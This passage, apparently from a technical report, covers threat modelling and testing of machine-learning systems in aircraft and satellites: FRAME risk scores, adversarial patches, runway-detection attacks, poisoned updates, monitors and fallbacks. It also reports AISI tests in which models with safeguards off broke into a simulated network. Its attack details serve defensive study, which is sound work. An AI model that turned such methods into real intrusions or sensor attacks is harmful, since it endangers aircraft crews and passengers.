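The user chooses one type of attacker and answers 33 questions. Eleven are about how serious various outcomes would be, such as wrong answers to inputs the attacker selects. Another 18 cover the conditions for an attack, including how easily the attacker could alter training data or place something in front of a sensor. The last four are about the model, its task, its data and its field of use. A language model rewords the questions to suit the system, and FRAME converts the answers on impact and security into numbers between 0 and 1.

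A fixed table links each attack to its *feasibility factors*, the conditions that affect whether an attacker can carry it out. The researchers built this table from the literature with advice from experts. For an attack *a*, FRAME multiplies the scores of all its factors:

F(a) = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ.

It then multiplies F(a) by a score for how easily the attacker could trigger the attack digitally, and separately by a score for how easily the attacker could trigger it physically. It takes the logarithm of each result and rescales it so that the least feasible attack gets 0 and the most feasible gets 1.

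Next, FRAME estimates how often the attack works from a dataset of published experiments. If no record matches the attack and the system exactly, it relaxes the criteria step by step. If Bᵢ is the average success rate at step *i* and wᵢ is the weight for that step, with closer matches weighted more heavily, the estimate is

SR = (w₁B₁ + w₂B₂ + …) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + …).

Multiplying the rescaled feasibility by SR gives a likelihood L for each way of triggering the attack. FRAME combines the two:

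L = 1 − (1 − L_digital)(1 − L_physical).

The impact score combines the severities sᵢ of the attack's possible outcomes. Shapira and colleagues write that it should rise with their number and severity, which calls for

I = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)….

The formula in their paper appears to be missing the first "1 −", without which more harmful attacks would get lower scores. The final score is 10 × L × I, with a maximum of 10.

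Suppose an attack on the traffic monitor has a rescaled feasibility of 0.2 digitally and 0.9 by radio, which counts here as a physical trigger. The published success rates are 0.9 and 0.6 respectively, and the impact is 0.9. All these figures are invented. Multiplying feasibility by success rate gives likelihoods of 0.18 and 0.54, so L = 1 − 0.82 × 0.46 ≈ 0.62, and the score is about 5.6.

FRAME also sets some scores to zero. For example, it rules out white-box attacks if the attacker sees only the model's decisions. This works only if the user considers the right stage of the attack. Someone who has copied the model from a maintenance laptop has white-box access, even if the cockpit display shows only warnings.

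### Judgement and data in the score

Only one of the main inputs consists of experimental results:

| Input | Where it comes from | Judgement or data |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of outcomes | The system's owner | Judgement |
| Conditions for an attack | The system's owner | Mostly judgement, with some facts such as how often developers retrain the model |
| Links between attacks and factors | The literature and experts | Judgement |
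| Success rates | Published experiments | Data |
| Weights for inexact matches | The researchers | Judgement |

The success rates may contain errors because a language model extracted them from papers. When Shapira and colleagues checked 50 records by hand, the average accuracy score was 0.8. Computer vision accounts for 56% of the publications. Availability attacks, which delay or disable a model, make up only 4% of the records. Researchers are also more likely to publish attacks that work, which may inflate the success rates.

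The number of factors also affects the score. If every factor scores 0.5, five of them multiply to 0.031 and ten to 0.001. FRAME's table lists about twice as many factors for some data-poisoning attacks as for some model-poisoning attacks, so part of the difference in their scores may come from how finely the experts divided the conditions.

The rescaling turns raw feasibilities of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.005 into 1, 0.5 and 0. If better security made every attack ten times less feasible, the rescaled values would be practically the same. So FRAME can help a team decide which attack on a system to examine first, but a low score does not show that the system is secure enough.

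Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six working systems, including an email security product, a mobile-network controller and a satellite communication system. For a model that ranks product reviews, the two highest-scoring attacks were forms of evasion, at 5.984 and 5.593. The next highest, an attack that slows the model down, scored 2.849. Across the six systems, three experts gave FRAME's overall accuracy an average rating of 9 out of 10. The result is encouraging, but the experts had seen FRAME's rankings before rating them. A stronger test would be to have experts rank the attacks independently and then compare their rankings with FRAME's.

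FRAME can also update a score after developers retrain a model on adversarial examples. It multiplies the old score by the attack's success rate against the retrained model, so a score of 6.0 and a success rate of 30% give 1.8. But the old score already includes the original success rate. If that was 60%, replacing it with 30% would halve the score to 3.0. The published method could therefore overstate how much retraining helps.

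### Applying FRAME to satellites

Shigol and colleagues, who include all three of FRAME's creators, adapted it to satellites. They described six tiers of attacker:

1. individuals and activists, who want attention or to test a system's limits;
2. commercial competitors, who might poison a rival's data to delay a launch;
3. terrorist groups, who want disruption and public distrust;
4. insiders, who could leak data, plant backdoors or interfere with retraining;
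5. organised criminals, who want money from ransom, theft or disruption for hire;
6. states, which might use subtle poisoning or compromised hardware.

They also added weights for how exposed a satellite system is. A higher weight means that an attack is more feasible.

| Property | Weights |
|---|---|
| Where the model runs | User equipment 1.0; ground systems 0.7; payload 0.4; the satellite's own control and power systems 0.1 |
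| Orbit | Low 1.0; medium 0.8; geostationary 0.7 |
| Operator | Private or research 0.8; commercial 0.5; government 0.2 |

Shigol and colleagues acknowledge that these weights are estimates. The low weight for government satellites reflects their stronger security, but these satellites may also attract the most capable attackers.

The study covered five applications. For each application, the table gives the average scores among the five highest-ranked attacks. A dash means no attack of that type was in the top five.

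| Application | Integrity | Availability | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Choosing radio channels to avoid jamming, in low orbit | 6.97 | 6.45 | – |
| B. Shaping the beams of a geostationary satellite | 9.03 | 8.64 | 8.73 |
| C. Moving beams between areas and allocating frequencies | 8.93 | – | – |
| D. Detecting interference, at a ground control centre | 8.34 | – | 8.41 |
| E. Detecting faults from a satellite's telemetry | 7.23 | 6.26 | 6.36 |

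Integrity attacks had the highest average score in every application except D, where privacy attacks averaged slightly higher. One form of model poisoning, in which the attacker changes the model and observes only its decisions, appeared in four of the five applications, with an average score of 8.42. The corresponding form of evasion appeared in two, with an average of 7.99.

Shigol and colleagues' own scores do not support their conclusion that anti-jamming control and telemetry-based fault detection are especially vulnerable. Those two applications, A and E, have the lowest integrity scores of the five. Losing either function could still be especially harmful to a mission, but they do not argue this. An engineer should therefore not use their conclusion to decide which satellite function to protect first.

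The finding that membership inference poses little practical risk is more convincing, because learning that a particular recording was in the training set does not change what the satellite does. The study also omits the attack from its list of recurring threats, although its earlier relevance table marks the attack as highly relevant to telemetry analysis.

The researchers tested their weights by varying them, for example by widening the gap between the weights for low and geostationary orbits, and integrity attacks still ranked highest. This is weaker support than it seems, because a satellite's orbit is the same for every attack on it, so changing that weight probably wouldn't alter which attack ranks first.

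Shigol and colleagues took the five applications from research papers and did not attack any of them. The scores are not broken down by attacker tier, so readers cannot compare the risk from an activist with the risk from a state. The study describes application C as running on the satellite, but a chart labels it ground-based, and the two locations have different weights (0.4 and 0.7, respectively). The researchers call for tests with real hardware, satellite-specific data and expert surveys to improve the weights.

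FRAME also measures harm to a mission, which is not the same as harm to people. An aircraft manufacturer whose model depends on a satellite link would therefore have to work out what hazard each attack could create on the aircraft.

### Cheap AI-assisted intrusion and old ratings

Feasibility ratings can go out of date quickly. On 22 September 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

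Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers use AI agents that search thoroughly, learn from failed attempts and cost little to run. The attackers exploit old weaknesses and their activity is easy to detect, though the NCSC warns that later tools may be stealthier.

Other countries report similar attacks. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) describes five confirmed attacks, four of which succeeded. Two of those four hit critical infrastructure operators but caused no major disruption. Italy's national incident response team observed agents breaking into many systems within a few hours.

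*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a test that gives a better idea of the time and cost. The two models attacked a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both broke in on every completed run without human help. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* gives GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest time as 5 hours 18 minutes and its median cost per success as $168.

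AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models more internal access than AISI had intended. The result therefore doesn't show that the models could break into any well-defended company. But an analyst can no longer assume that an intrusion like this one takes a skilled team several weeks.

For the poisoned update, steps 1 and 2 have become easier. If the team rated the scenario low because breaking into the developer's network seemed the hardest part, that rating is now too low. Step 3 may now be the hardest, because the attacker still has to understand the flight data well enough to relabel it usefully. But different people could do different steps. Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, quotes the agency's finding that some AI-driven intrusions gave people a foothold for further work inside a network, and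 a machine-learning expert could start from such a foothold.

To send false broadcasts, an attacker still needs a transmitter within range of the aircraft, which an AI agent that scans company networks doesn't provide. Teams should therefore look first at scenarios in which the difficulty of a network intrusion lowered the rating, such as replacing a model in the supplier's store or stealing it to rehearse an evasion attack.

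Easier intrusion also makes more companies likely targets. A skilled criminal might not have spent weeks on a small labelling contractor, but an agent can attack many companies at once. The Swiss victims included small and medium-sized firms. The answer to FRAME's question about how easily an attacker could tamper with the training data, for example, may change even if the contractor's security has not.

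The severity ratings can stay as they are. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) describes AI as unlikely to change attackers' basic goals.

The NCSC now considers risk analyses from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date, and expects openly available models to reach similar capabilities during 2027. Analysts should therefore date each rating and record what they assumed about attackers' tools. The traffic monitor's yearly release is a good time to review these assumptions, but the change in autumn 2026 took only two months, so someone with the authority to reopen a rating also has to follow the agencies' reports between releases.

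## Testing the attacks and the safeguards against them

A feasibility rating is a judgement until someone tries the attack. Before testing a scenario, the team must define what the attacker knows and can access, what counts as success, and which hazard success would cause. For false broadcasts against the traffic monitor, success could mean that the model labels one dangerous track as normal, or that the crew is not warned in time to turn away. The first can happen many times without the second, so a success rate means little unless the testers state which outcome they counted.

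### Recorded data, simulation and physical trials

The cheapest tests use recorded data. Testers take inputs that the model handles correctly, alter them within the limits of the scenario, run the model again and count how many answers change. They can repeat this thousands of times and compare many models. But the recording does not change in response to the model's output, so if the model gives a bad steering cue, the next image still shows what the camera saw on the original flight. Testers who edit a file also assume that an attacker could produce the same input in the real world.

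In a *closed-loop* simulation, the model's output moves the simulated vehicle, which changes what the sensors receive next. A small error may grow as the vehicle drifts off course, or it may disappear once the camera gets a better view. *AD²* (2026) tested three black-box attacks on driving software this way in the CARLA driving simulator: blurring the camera image with sound, distorting it with electromagnetic interference, and inserting ghost objects. The results of such tests depend on how faithfully the simulator draws the scene and imitates the driver or crew.

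Physical trials include the printer, the light, the lens and the distance. They are slow and expensive, so the samples are small, and a small sample without a single success proves little. If an attack fails in all of *n* independent trials, testers can say with 95% confidence only that its success rate is below

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 21 trials this limit is 13.3%. Lowering it to 1% would take about 300 failed attacks, and lowering it to one in a billion, the figure aviation uses for catastrophic failures, would take about three billion.

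### Printed patterns seen from the air

A drone that chooses its own landing site must detect any car parked there. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) tested whether printed patterns could hide cars from a YOLOv3 detector viewing them from overhead. They had white-box access to the detector. They designed the patterns on a computer, printed them and filmed three cars from a building at a height of about 40 metres and from a drone at about 60 metres.

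The table compares a sheet on the car's roof with strips laid around the car. The detection score (mean average precision) accounts for both missed and false detections. It was 56.2% without any pattern. The last column shows the results from the building.

| Placement | Detection score, random pattern | Detection score, optimised pattern | Fall in confidence, edited images | Confidence remaining, printed patterns |
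|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 20.0% | 6.0% | 73% | 20–34% |
| Around the car | 27.3% | 7.5% | 86% | 43–75% |

The strips reduced the detector's confidence more than the roof sheet did in edited images, but less in the street. A team that tested only with edited images would have prepared for the wrong pattern. When the roof sheet was viewed from the drone, the detector kept between 21% and 75% of its original confidence, depending on the setting.

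Woo and Lee attribute the loss of detection mainly to the optimised designs. In their controls, however, a random pattern on the roof sheet lowered the score from 56.2% to 20.0%, which is 72% of the total fall. An attacker who knows nothing about the model might therefore achieve much of the effect with a randomly patterned sheet.

In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) compared every attack with an ordinary decal of the same size. They had white-box access to two models and tried the same decals on others, mostly in simulated aerial images. Against four vehicle detectors, the optimised decals succeeded 2.9% to 6.8% of the time and ordinary ones 1.1% to 4.9%. Optimisation raised the success rate by at most 2.6 percentage points.

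Models that label every pixel were more vulnerable, but against one of them the attack's success rate fell from 69% at heights of 19–30 metres to 4% at 50–63 metres. A scenario for this attack has to state the height, because the same decal could justify opposite ratings at different heights.

Shrestha and colleagues also stuck printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances that corresponded to those heights. None of the 21 comparable attempts succeeded, which gives the upper limit of 13.3% calculated above. The simulation had predicted a success rate of 12.1%, so the results are consistent with both a decal that never works and one that works as often as predicted. They estimate that it would take around a hundred usable pairs of photographs to tell the difference, and they warn against applying the limit to full-size vehicles outdoors.

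Neither experiment connected the detector to an aircraft's controls. A drone descending towards a car would film it for several seconds at closer and closer range, which should give the detector more chances to find the car.

### Searching for the worst case on a runway approach

Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, tested a landing-vision system at Airbus. A neural network finds the runway's four corners in an image, and a geometric solver uses them to calculate the aircraft's position. Using 100 recorded images, the researchers looked for the camera roll and contrast that would produce the largest position error, and counted an error above 1,000 metres as a failure.

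They compared three ways of searching. The first, a standard white-box attack, follows the gradient, the direction in which the error rises fastest. The second tries random values. The third, GeoRobust, needs only the system's outputs. It divides the range of possible values into boxes and keeps subdividing those that could still contain the worst case.

GeoRobust found the most failures, and the standard white-box gradient attack often did worse than random guessing. With up to 10 degrees of roll and moderate changes in contrast, the gradient attack stalled at a median error of about 500 metres, while GeoRobust passed 1,000 metres within two seconds of computing time per image. A team that used only the gradient attack would have concluded that the system was much more robust than it was.

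The system was most sensitive near the runway. Within about 2,600 metres, searching over roughly 15 degrees of roll was enough to find failures for 90% of the images, compared with about 30 degrees farther out. Turbulence can cause such roll without an attacker.

The failure rate does not show how many approaches would end badly, because the researchers did not fly any simulated approaches. They also recorded an error of 5,000 metres whenever the network could not find the runway, which treats missing guidance as a wrong position. The difference matters to the crew, who can go around if the guidance disappears but could be led towards the ground by a believable wrong position.

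GeoRobust's theoretical guarantee of finding the worst case also assumes that the network keeps selecting the same runway candidate. A false runway painted nearby could make the network switch to another candidate, so this attack needs a separate test.

### Why a fooled model need not mean an unsafe vehicle

Road-sign recognition provides the clearest evidence of the gap between attacking a model and attacking a vehicle. *Rogue Signs* (2018) reported that altered signs and logos made the model give the attacker's chosen answer in more than 95% of video frames. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) described the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. It remained unclear how many cars were vulnerable.

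Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four recent production cars from popular brands. Without access to the cars' software, they used two public models to design stickers meant to hide stop signs and speed-limit signs, following three published attacks. They drove each car past the signs three times for each combination, and counted an attack as successful only if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

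Of 30 combinations tested, 28 failed every time. The other two succeeded every time, both by hiding a stop sign from the same car. The overall success rate was 6.7%, against an average of 51.6% that the original papers reported on other models. An average would be a poor guide for that car's manufacturer, because the car's owners face an attack that worked in every trial.

Three of the four cars remembered a sign after seeing it for one second and kept it in memory for at least a minute, until they had passed its position. This makes signs harder to hide. Suppose the camera has ten independent chances to recognise a sign and the attack defeats each with a probability of 0.9. It then hides the sign from the car with a probability of

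0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

The same memory makes it easier to add a false sign. If the model mistakes a fake sign for a real one with a probability of 0.1 at each chance, the fake succeeds at least once in ten chances with a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65. A designer who adds memory to the traffic monitor would face the same trade-off between missing real aircraft and reporting ones that aren't there.

Memory cannot explain all the failed attacks. The one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, and the car fooled by the two attacks had it. The tests also took place at 5 miles per hour, which gave the cameras many chances to see each sign. Hiding a sign might be easier at normal speeds.

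Attacks can also remain effective in closed-loop tests. *ReasonBreak* (2026) tested attacks on two versions of a driving model that reasons about the scene before choosing a path. Attempts to change the path succeeded in 72% of closed-loop trials against the first version and 48% against the second. Successful attacks typically led to new safety violations. Attempts to suppress the reasoning altogether never worked.

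Research on aircraft collision avoidance shows that closed-loop testing can also reveal dangers that separate tests miss. This research began with an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells drones which way to turn. The prototype used neural networks in place of a large table of advice. *DeepSafe* (2017) found inputs for which slight changes produced wrong advice. Experts on the system confirmed these findings but considered them minor border cases. *ReLUSyn* (2021) considered an attacker who alters sensor readings so that the network chooses, for example, a strong left turn instead of a strong right one.

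Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, then analysed whole encounters. They found the prototype unsafe even with no attacker, perfect sensors, immediate and ideal manoeuvres, and another aircraft that flew straight. An analyst who relied on the experts' opinion of individual wrong answers could have missed this.

### Protecting the data and the updates

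*Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) divides safeguards for learned systems into safer design and error detection during operation. Neither kind will reliably remove a well-made backdoor, so a threat model also has to cover what happens before training.

A digital signature on a training file reveals any change made after signing, and a record of the file's origin shows who could have changed it earlier. In the poisoned-update scenario, a signature would expose the relabelled tracks only if it covered the labels and the attacker could not sign files with the stolen account. A signature would not detect false labels that a contractor added before signing. The benefit depends on which attack routes signing blocks, so a success rate is a poor measure of it. The added work is mostly administrative, since someone has to manage the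 keys and a second person should approve changes.

Before releasing a new version of the traffic monitor, developers can run both it and the old version on the same protected recordings and investigate every answer that differs. The aircraft should accept only signed model files, and technicians should be able to restore the previous version.

The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* (2025) adds two measures against poisoning: removing suspicious samples, and using training methods that limit the influence of any that remain. Both could have a hidden drawback for the traffic monitor, because the rare tracks that look suspicious may include the dangerous encounters the model most needs to learn.

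### Making the model harder to fool

In *adversarial training*, developers train the model on attacked inputs as well as ordinary ones. They look for parameters θ that keep the loss low even after the worst allowed change δ to each example:

minimise over θ the sum of max over δ of loss(h_θ(xᵢ + δ), uᵢ).

Adversarial training takes longer than ordinary training because developers must search for an attack at each step. The model also learns to resist only the kinds of change included in training. If developers use a weak search, like the gradient attack on the runway system, they prepare it only for weak attacks. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026), which covers small drones, reports that training with realistic physical changes improves robustness. The European Defence Agency warns that defences can make a model less accurate or efficient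 in normal use, so testers should measure ordinary performance again after adding a defence.

In formal verification, a solver can prove that no input within a defined region changes the model's answer, which rules out every attack confined to that region. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) proved safety for 177 input regions of an ACAS Xu network, ruling out all wrong answers in 125 of them and only particular wrong answers in the other 52.

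Such proofs do not cover inputs outside the regions, and the computation that exact methods require can grow exponentially with the size of the network. GeoRobust eliminated more than 80% of the search area within ten rounds, and Theau and Ducoffe propose using exact verification on what is left. This would save a lot of computation, but the final proof would still depend on GeoRobust having discarded the rest correctly.

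### Checks during operation

An input check looks for signs of an attack before the model uses the data. For example, software can find a suspicious patch in an image and replace it with a plausible background. The drone survey reports that printed patches can succeed more than 80% of the time and that one method of removing them cuts success by about 30%. An attack that worked 80% of the time would still work about 50% of the time if the cut is in percentage points, or about 56% if it is proportional.

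Other checks compare different kinds of information. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) checked a robot's camera images against the robot's own sense of its position and movement. In closed-loop tests on the OpenVLA model, seven attacks reduced task success to between 0% and 10%. Adding the check, and intervening when it detected an attack, raised success to between 42% and 75%, with little effect on tasks without an attack. The robot still failed at least a quarter of its tasks under attack, so an aircraft would need another way to stay safe in those cases.

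Runtime monitors can also examine the model's output. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which accompanies a runway image dataset, describes a landing system that estimates its own uncertainty and uses a monitoring method adapted from satellite navigation. Satellite receivers use that method to compare redundant signals and find one that disagrees with the others. A similar check on a runway's four detected corners could expose one that is misplaced, but it might miss a false runway whose corners are all consistent with each other.

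False alarms are a major drawback of any monitor. A monitor that checks ten images a second and wrongly rejects one in a thousand would raise an average of 1.8 false alarms over the 1,800 checks in a three-minute approach. Requiring several rejections in a row would reduce the number of false alarms but delay the response to a real attack.

### Falling back on a conventional function

Detecting an attack helps only if the aircraft can then respond safely. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) describes two established designs that could contain a learned function.

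In the first, a simple monitor checks the learned function and can disconnect it or mark its output as invalid. Developers could then build the monitor to DAL A and the learned function to DAL C. This protects against wrong outputs, but the aircraft must be able to operate without the function after the monitor disconnects it. A range check will rarely be enough, because a dangerous steering cue can be within the normal range. A more capable monitor will usually be more complex and harder to verify.

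In the second design, a backup takes over when the main function fails. Fenn and colleagues suggest giving the backup DAL A and the learned function DAL C, the reverse of the usual arrangement. The handover is the weak point because the learned function would have to detect its own failure, and they found little evidence that such functions can do this reliably.

Combining a monitor with a backup solves some of these problems, but it also gives the attacker a new target. An attacker who cannot make the runway detector give false guidance might still trigger its monitor on every approach. The crew would then have to rely on the backup each time, possibly in weather that makes it harder to use. Testers should therefore count attacks that force a fallback as well as those that escape detection.

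### Testing against an attacker who knows the safeguard

An *adaptive* attacker knows about a safeguard and designs the attack to defeat it. It is reasonable to assume such an attacker for a safety-critical product that may stay in service for decades, since attackers can learn how it works from former employees, suppliers and published papers. A safeguard that stops only attacks designed without it in mind may lose most of its value once attackers learn of it.

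*Gradient masking* can make a model look more robust in testing than it is. This defence, which the European Defence Agency lists among the available techniques, hides the gradients that white-box attacks use to adjust an input, so the standard attack fails. But the model may still give wrong answers to some inputs, and an attacker can look for those inputs with random changes, a substitute model, or a method such as GeoRobust.

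A weak attack can give the same false reassurance by accident. When Shrestha and colleagues first attacked the Swin-T model, their optimisation failed and the resulting decal worked no better than an ordinary one. They could have concluded that the model's design made it immune. After they corrected the optimisation, the decal beat the ordinary one by 5.6 percentage points.

A sound adaptive test might go as follows:

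1. Show that the attack works on the unprotected model. Otherwise its failure against the protected one means nothing.
2. Give the testers the safeguard's design, software and alarm thresholds.
3. Change the attacker's aim to include avoiding the alarm. Against the robot's consistency check, for instance, the attacker would look for a patch that misleads the model while the images still agree with the robot's movements.
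4. Replace any part that blocks the gradient with an equivalent that does not. Theau and Ducoffe did this with the geometric solver in the runway system.
5. Try random changes and a search that does not use gradients. If either beats the white-box attack, the white-box attack is too weak.
6. Report the remaining success rate together with false alarms, missed attacks and performance on normal inputs.

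Shrestha and colleagues add that testers also need an ordinary object of the same size for comparison when they evaluate a defence. If a plain sheet hides part of a car from the detector, a defence that restores detection may have compensated for the hidden part rather than countered the attack.

Adaptive testing still depends on the testers' skill and time. A failed attempt shows that these testers did not get past the safeguards with this budget. That is useful evidence for a rating as long as the report includes the budget.

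### When two channels fail together

If two redundant channels each fail once in 10,000 demands and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million:

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸.

The second channel makes the system 10,000 times less likely to fail, but an attack that transfers between the channels removes this benefit.

In the original papers on the three sign-hiding attacks that Wang and colleagues tested, attacks designed on one model worked on others 18.9%, 46.1% and 89.8% of the time. These rates give an idea of the possible range. If an attack always fools the first channel and transfers to the second at one of these rates, it fools both channels at that rate.

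| Situation | Chance that the second channel fails when the first does | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent random failures | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million demands |
| Attack with the lowest transfer rate | 18.9% | 18.9% of attacked demands |
| Attack with the highest transfer rate | 89.8% | 89.8% of attacked demands |
| Attack that always transfers | 100% | Every attacked demand |

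Even very rare attacks would then cause most joint failures. If an attacker interfered with one demand in a million, an illustrative figure, joint failures would be about 20 times (at the lowest transfer rate) to about 90 times (at the highest) as frequent as originally calculated.

Models with different network designs can still be vulnerable to the same attack. The decal that Shrestha and colleagues optimised against Swin-T beat an ordinary decal by 5.6 points on that model and by 6.0 points on ConvNeXt-T, which has a different design. The effect of a decal made for ConvNeXt-T fell from 15.2 points on that model to 3.2 on Swin-T. These figures come from single runs, but the difference between them is a reason for testers to measure transfer in both directions.

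A second channel that measures a different physical quantity, such as a radio altimeter alongside a camera, would force the attacker to carry out two attacks at once. Testers should still look for shared inputs, such as a runway database that both channels use.

The same problem affects development assurance levels (DALs). Aviation guidance allows developers to give one of two channels a lower DAL if they can show that the channels are sufficiently independent. If an attack transfers between the channels, the developers lose part of their justification for the lower level.

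### Safety nets for collision avoidance

One recent safeguard removes all of a neural network's known errors, within certain limits. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) applied it to HCAS and VCAS, simplified public versions of collision-avoidance systems that give horizontal and vertical advice. Conventional versions look up the right manoeuvre in a table, but the full table needs at least 4 GiB of memory, more than current avionics computers have. Neural networks can store the advice in much less space, but with some errors.

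The researchers at the German Aerospace Center built their safety nets in four steps:

1. They divided each input, such as distance or relative altitude, into fixed values. The combinations form a grid.
2. They trained networks to reproduce the original table's advice at every grid point.
3. They ran the networks on every point and stored the correct advice wherever a network was wrong.
4. In operation, the system rounds the current situation to the nearest grid point. It uses the stored correction if there is one, and the network's answer otherwise.

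| | HCAS, horizontal | VCAS, vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average share of points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Time per answer on a desktop processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

The combined system agrees with the original table at every grid point, even if the network is poor, because a worse network is simply given more corrections. The sizes would be much larger for a real product, because HCAS makes simplifications such as assuming that both aircraft always fly at the same fixed speed. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full horizontal system would have about 1.2 billion grid points per network.

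The guarantee does hold against the kind of attack that *DeepSafe* looked for, which makes small changes to an input. An attacker cannot exploit an unexpected answer between the training points, because the system gives the network only inputs that the developers have checked.

Rounding leaves a smaller vulnerability. An attacker who slightly changes a measurement near the midpoint between two grid points can make the system round to the other one, where the advice may differ. In HCAS, grid points for distance are 25 feet apart at very close range but 8,000 feet apart at the longest range, and those for bearing are 9 degrees apart. Earlier safety nets avoided this by proving the advice correct throughout whole boxes of inputs, though only for a much more restricted set of encounters.

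False sensor data defeats the guarantee's purpose even though the guarantee still holds. The planned use assumes that both aircraft broadcast their positions by ADS-B. If someone broadcasts a position on the left for an aircraft that does not exist, the system may advise a right turn, as the table prescribes, possibly towards real traffic. An independent check, such as a direct radar measurement, could reveal that the broadcast is false.

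The guarantee also applies only to the files that the developers checked. An attacker who replaces a network or deletes some corrections during maintenance can bring the errors back, so the aircraft must verify signatures on both the networks and the corrections. Agreement with the table does not prove that the table's advice will avoid a collision with a pilot who is deliberately trying to cause one.

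Safety nets suit collision avoidance because a few numbers describe each encounter. There are far too many possible camera images to check. Even a greyscale image of 10 by 10 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has about 10²⁴¹ possibilities, so developers cannot build such a safety net for a network that finds a runway in raw images.

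## A worked example: a camera-based landing aid

Nobody can check every image that a runway-finding network might receive, so a threat model has to identify which situations deserve testing and protection. This section applies the whole procedure, from map to remaining risk, to a hypothetical landing aid. All figures for the aid itself are illustrative.

The aid uses a neural network to estimate, from the images of one forward-facing camera, how far the aircraft is to the left or right of the runway's centre line and how far above or below the intended descent path. A display shows the pilot which way to correct. The aid is for airports without an instrument landing system, and it only advises. Once a year the manufacturer retrains the network on the ground with recordings from airline flights, and airlines load the new version wirelessly at the gate.

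The landing aid borrows some details from published designs to make the example realistic. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that calculates an aircraft's sideways position and heading from camera images, after a filter has discarded unusual ones. The landing aid has a similar filter, and it changes its advice only when at least eight of the last twelve images agree. The idea for this rule comes from an airport warning system that Pai (2025) analyses in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*.

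### Why the failure is major

The safety engineers list two hazards. The aid could show a believable but wrong position, or its guidance could disappear late in the approach. The engineers class both as major, which gives the aid a development assurance level (DAL) of C and each hazard a tolerable probability of about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour.

Failures of Pai's system, which warns crews taxiing towards a No Entry sign, have a lower classification of minor, with a tolerable probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour. This is because pilots should see the signs themselves and the warning is an extra layer of protection. The pilot is also the main protection when using the landing aid, but has less time. Twelve images at ten a second take 1.2 seconds, and Pai allows three seconds for a pilot to react. At 70 metres per second on a three-degree descent, the aircraft travels about 290 metres and loses 15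 metres of height in those 4.2 seconds.

The "major" classification depends on a rule that the pilot must see the runway by 500 feet or abandon the approach. If an airline used the aid to land in fog, the pilot might not see the runway well enough to correct the aid's errors. The engineers would then have to reconsider the severity of every scenario, even though the attacks would be no easier to carry out.

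### The map

The map has seven interfaces:

- Scene to camera: anyone who can put an object or a light in view can change the images, and nothing confirms that the scene is genuine.
- Network to display: the estimated position travels over wiring that technicians can reach in the hangar.
- Aircraft to airline: after each flight, the aircraft sends its images and satellite-navigation positions.
- Airline to manufacturer: the airline selects recordings for retraining, and its staff can alter them before sending them.
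- Recordings to training set: software calculates the label for each image from the recorded satellite position and the surveyed position of the runway.
- Manufacturer to airline: the manufacturer sends the finished model to the airline's update server.
- Update server to aircraft: the server signs the model file, and the aircraft installs any file with the server's signature.

Two of these design choices will matter, though they look harmless: the labels are only as accurate as the satellite positions, and the aircraft trusts the airline's server rather than the manufacturer.

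Five of the seven interfaces exist only to collect data or deliver updates, a part of a system that developers can easily neglect. In *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*, Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) applied a trial certification process to an airborne vehicle detector. They had version control for the model and the dataset, but no structured way to handle updates after certification.

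### Three scenarios

Someone places false markings or lights near a runway, and the network misclassifies them as part of it. The display shows a believable but wrong position, and the pilot begins to correct towards the wrong line.

An attacker uses an airline employee's account to alter recordings of approaches to one airport so that the images and positions no longer match. The manufacturer trains the next version of the landing aid on the altered recordings. That version gives wrong positions at that airport and works normally elsewhere.

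An attacker breaks into the airline's update server and alters a model file. The server then signs the altered file, and aircraft install it at the gate.

The table gives the techniques from the July 2026 release of ATLAS, with any ATT&CK technique to which MITRE links them.

| Scenario | Step | ATLAS technique | Maturity | Linked ATT&CK technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
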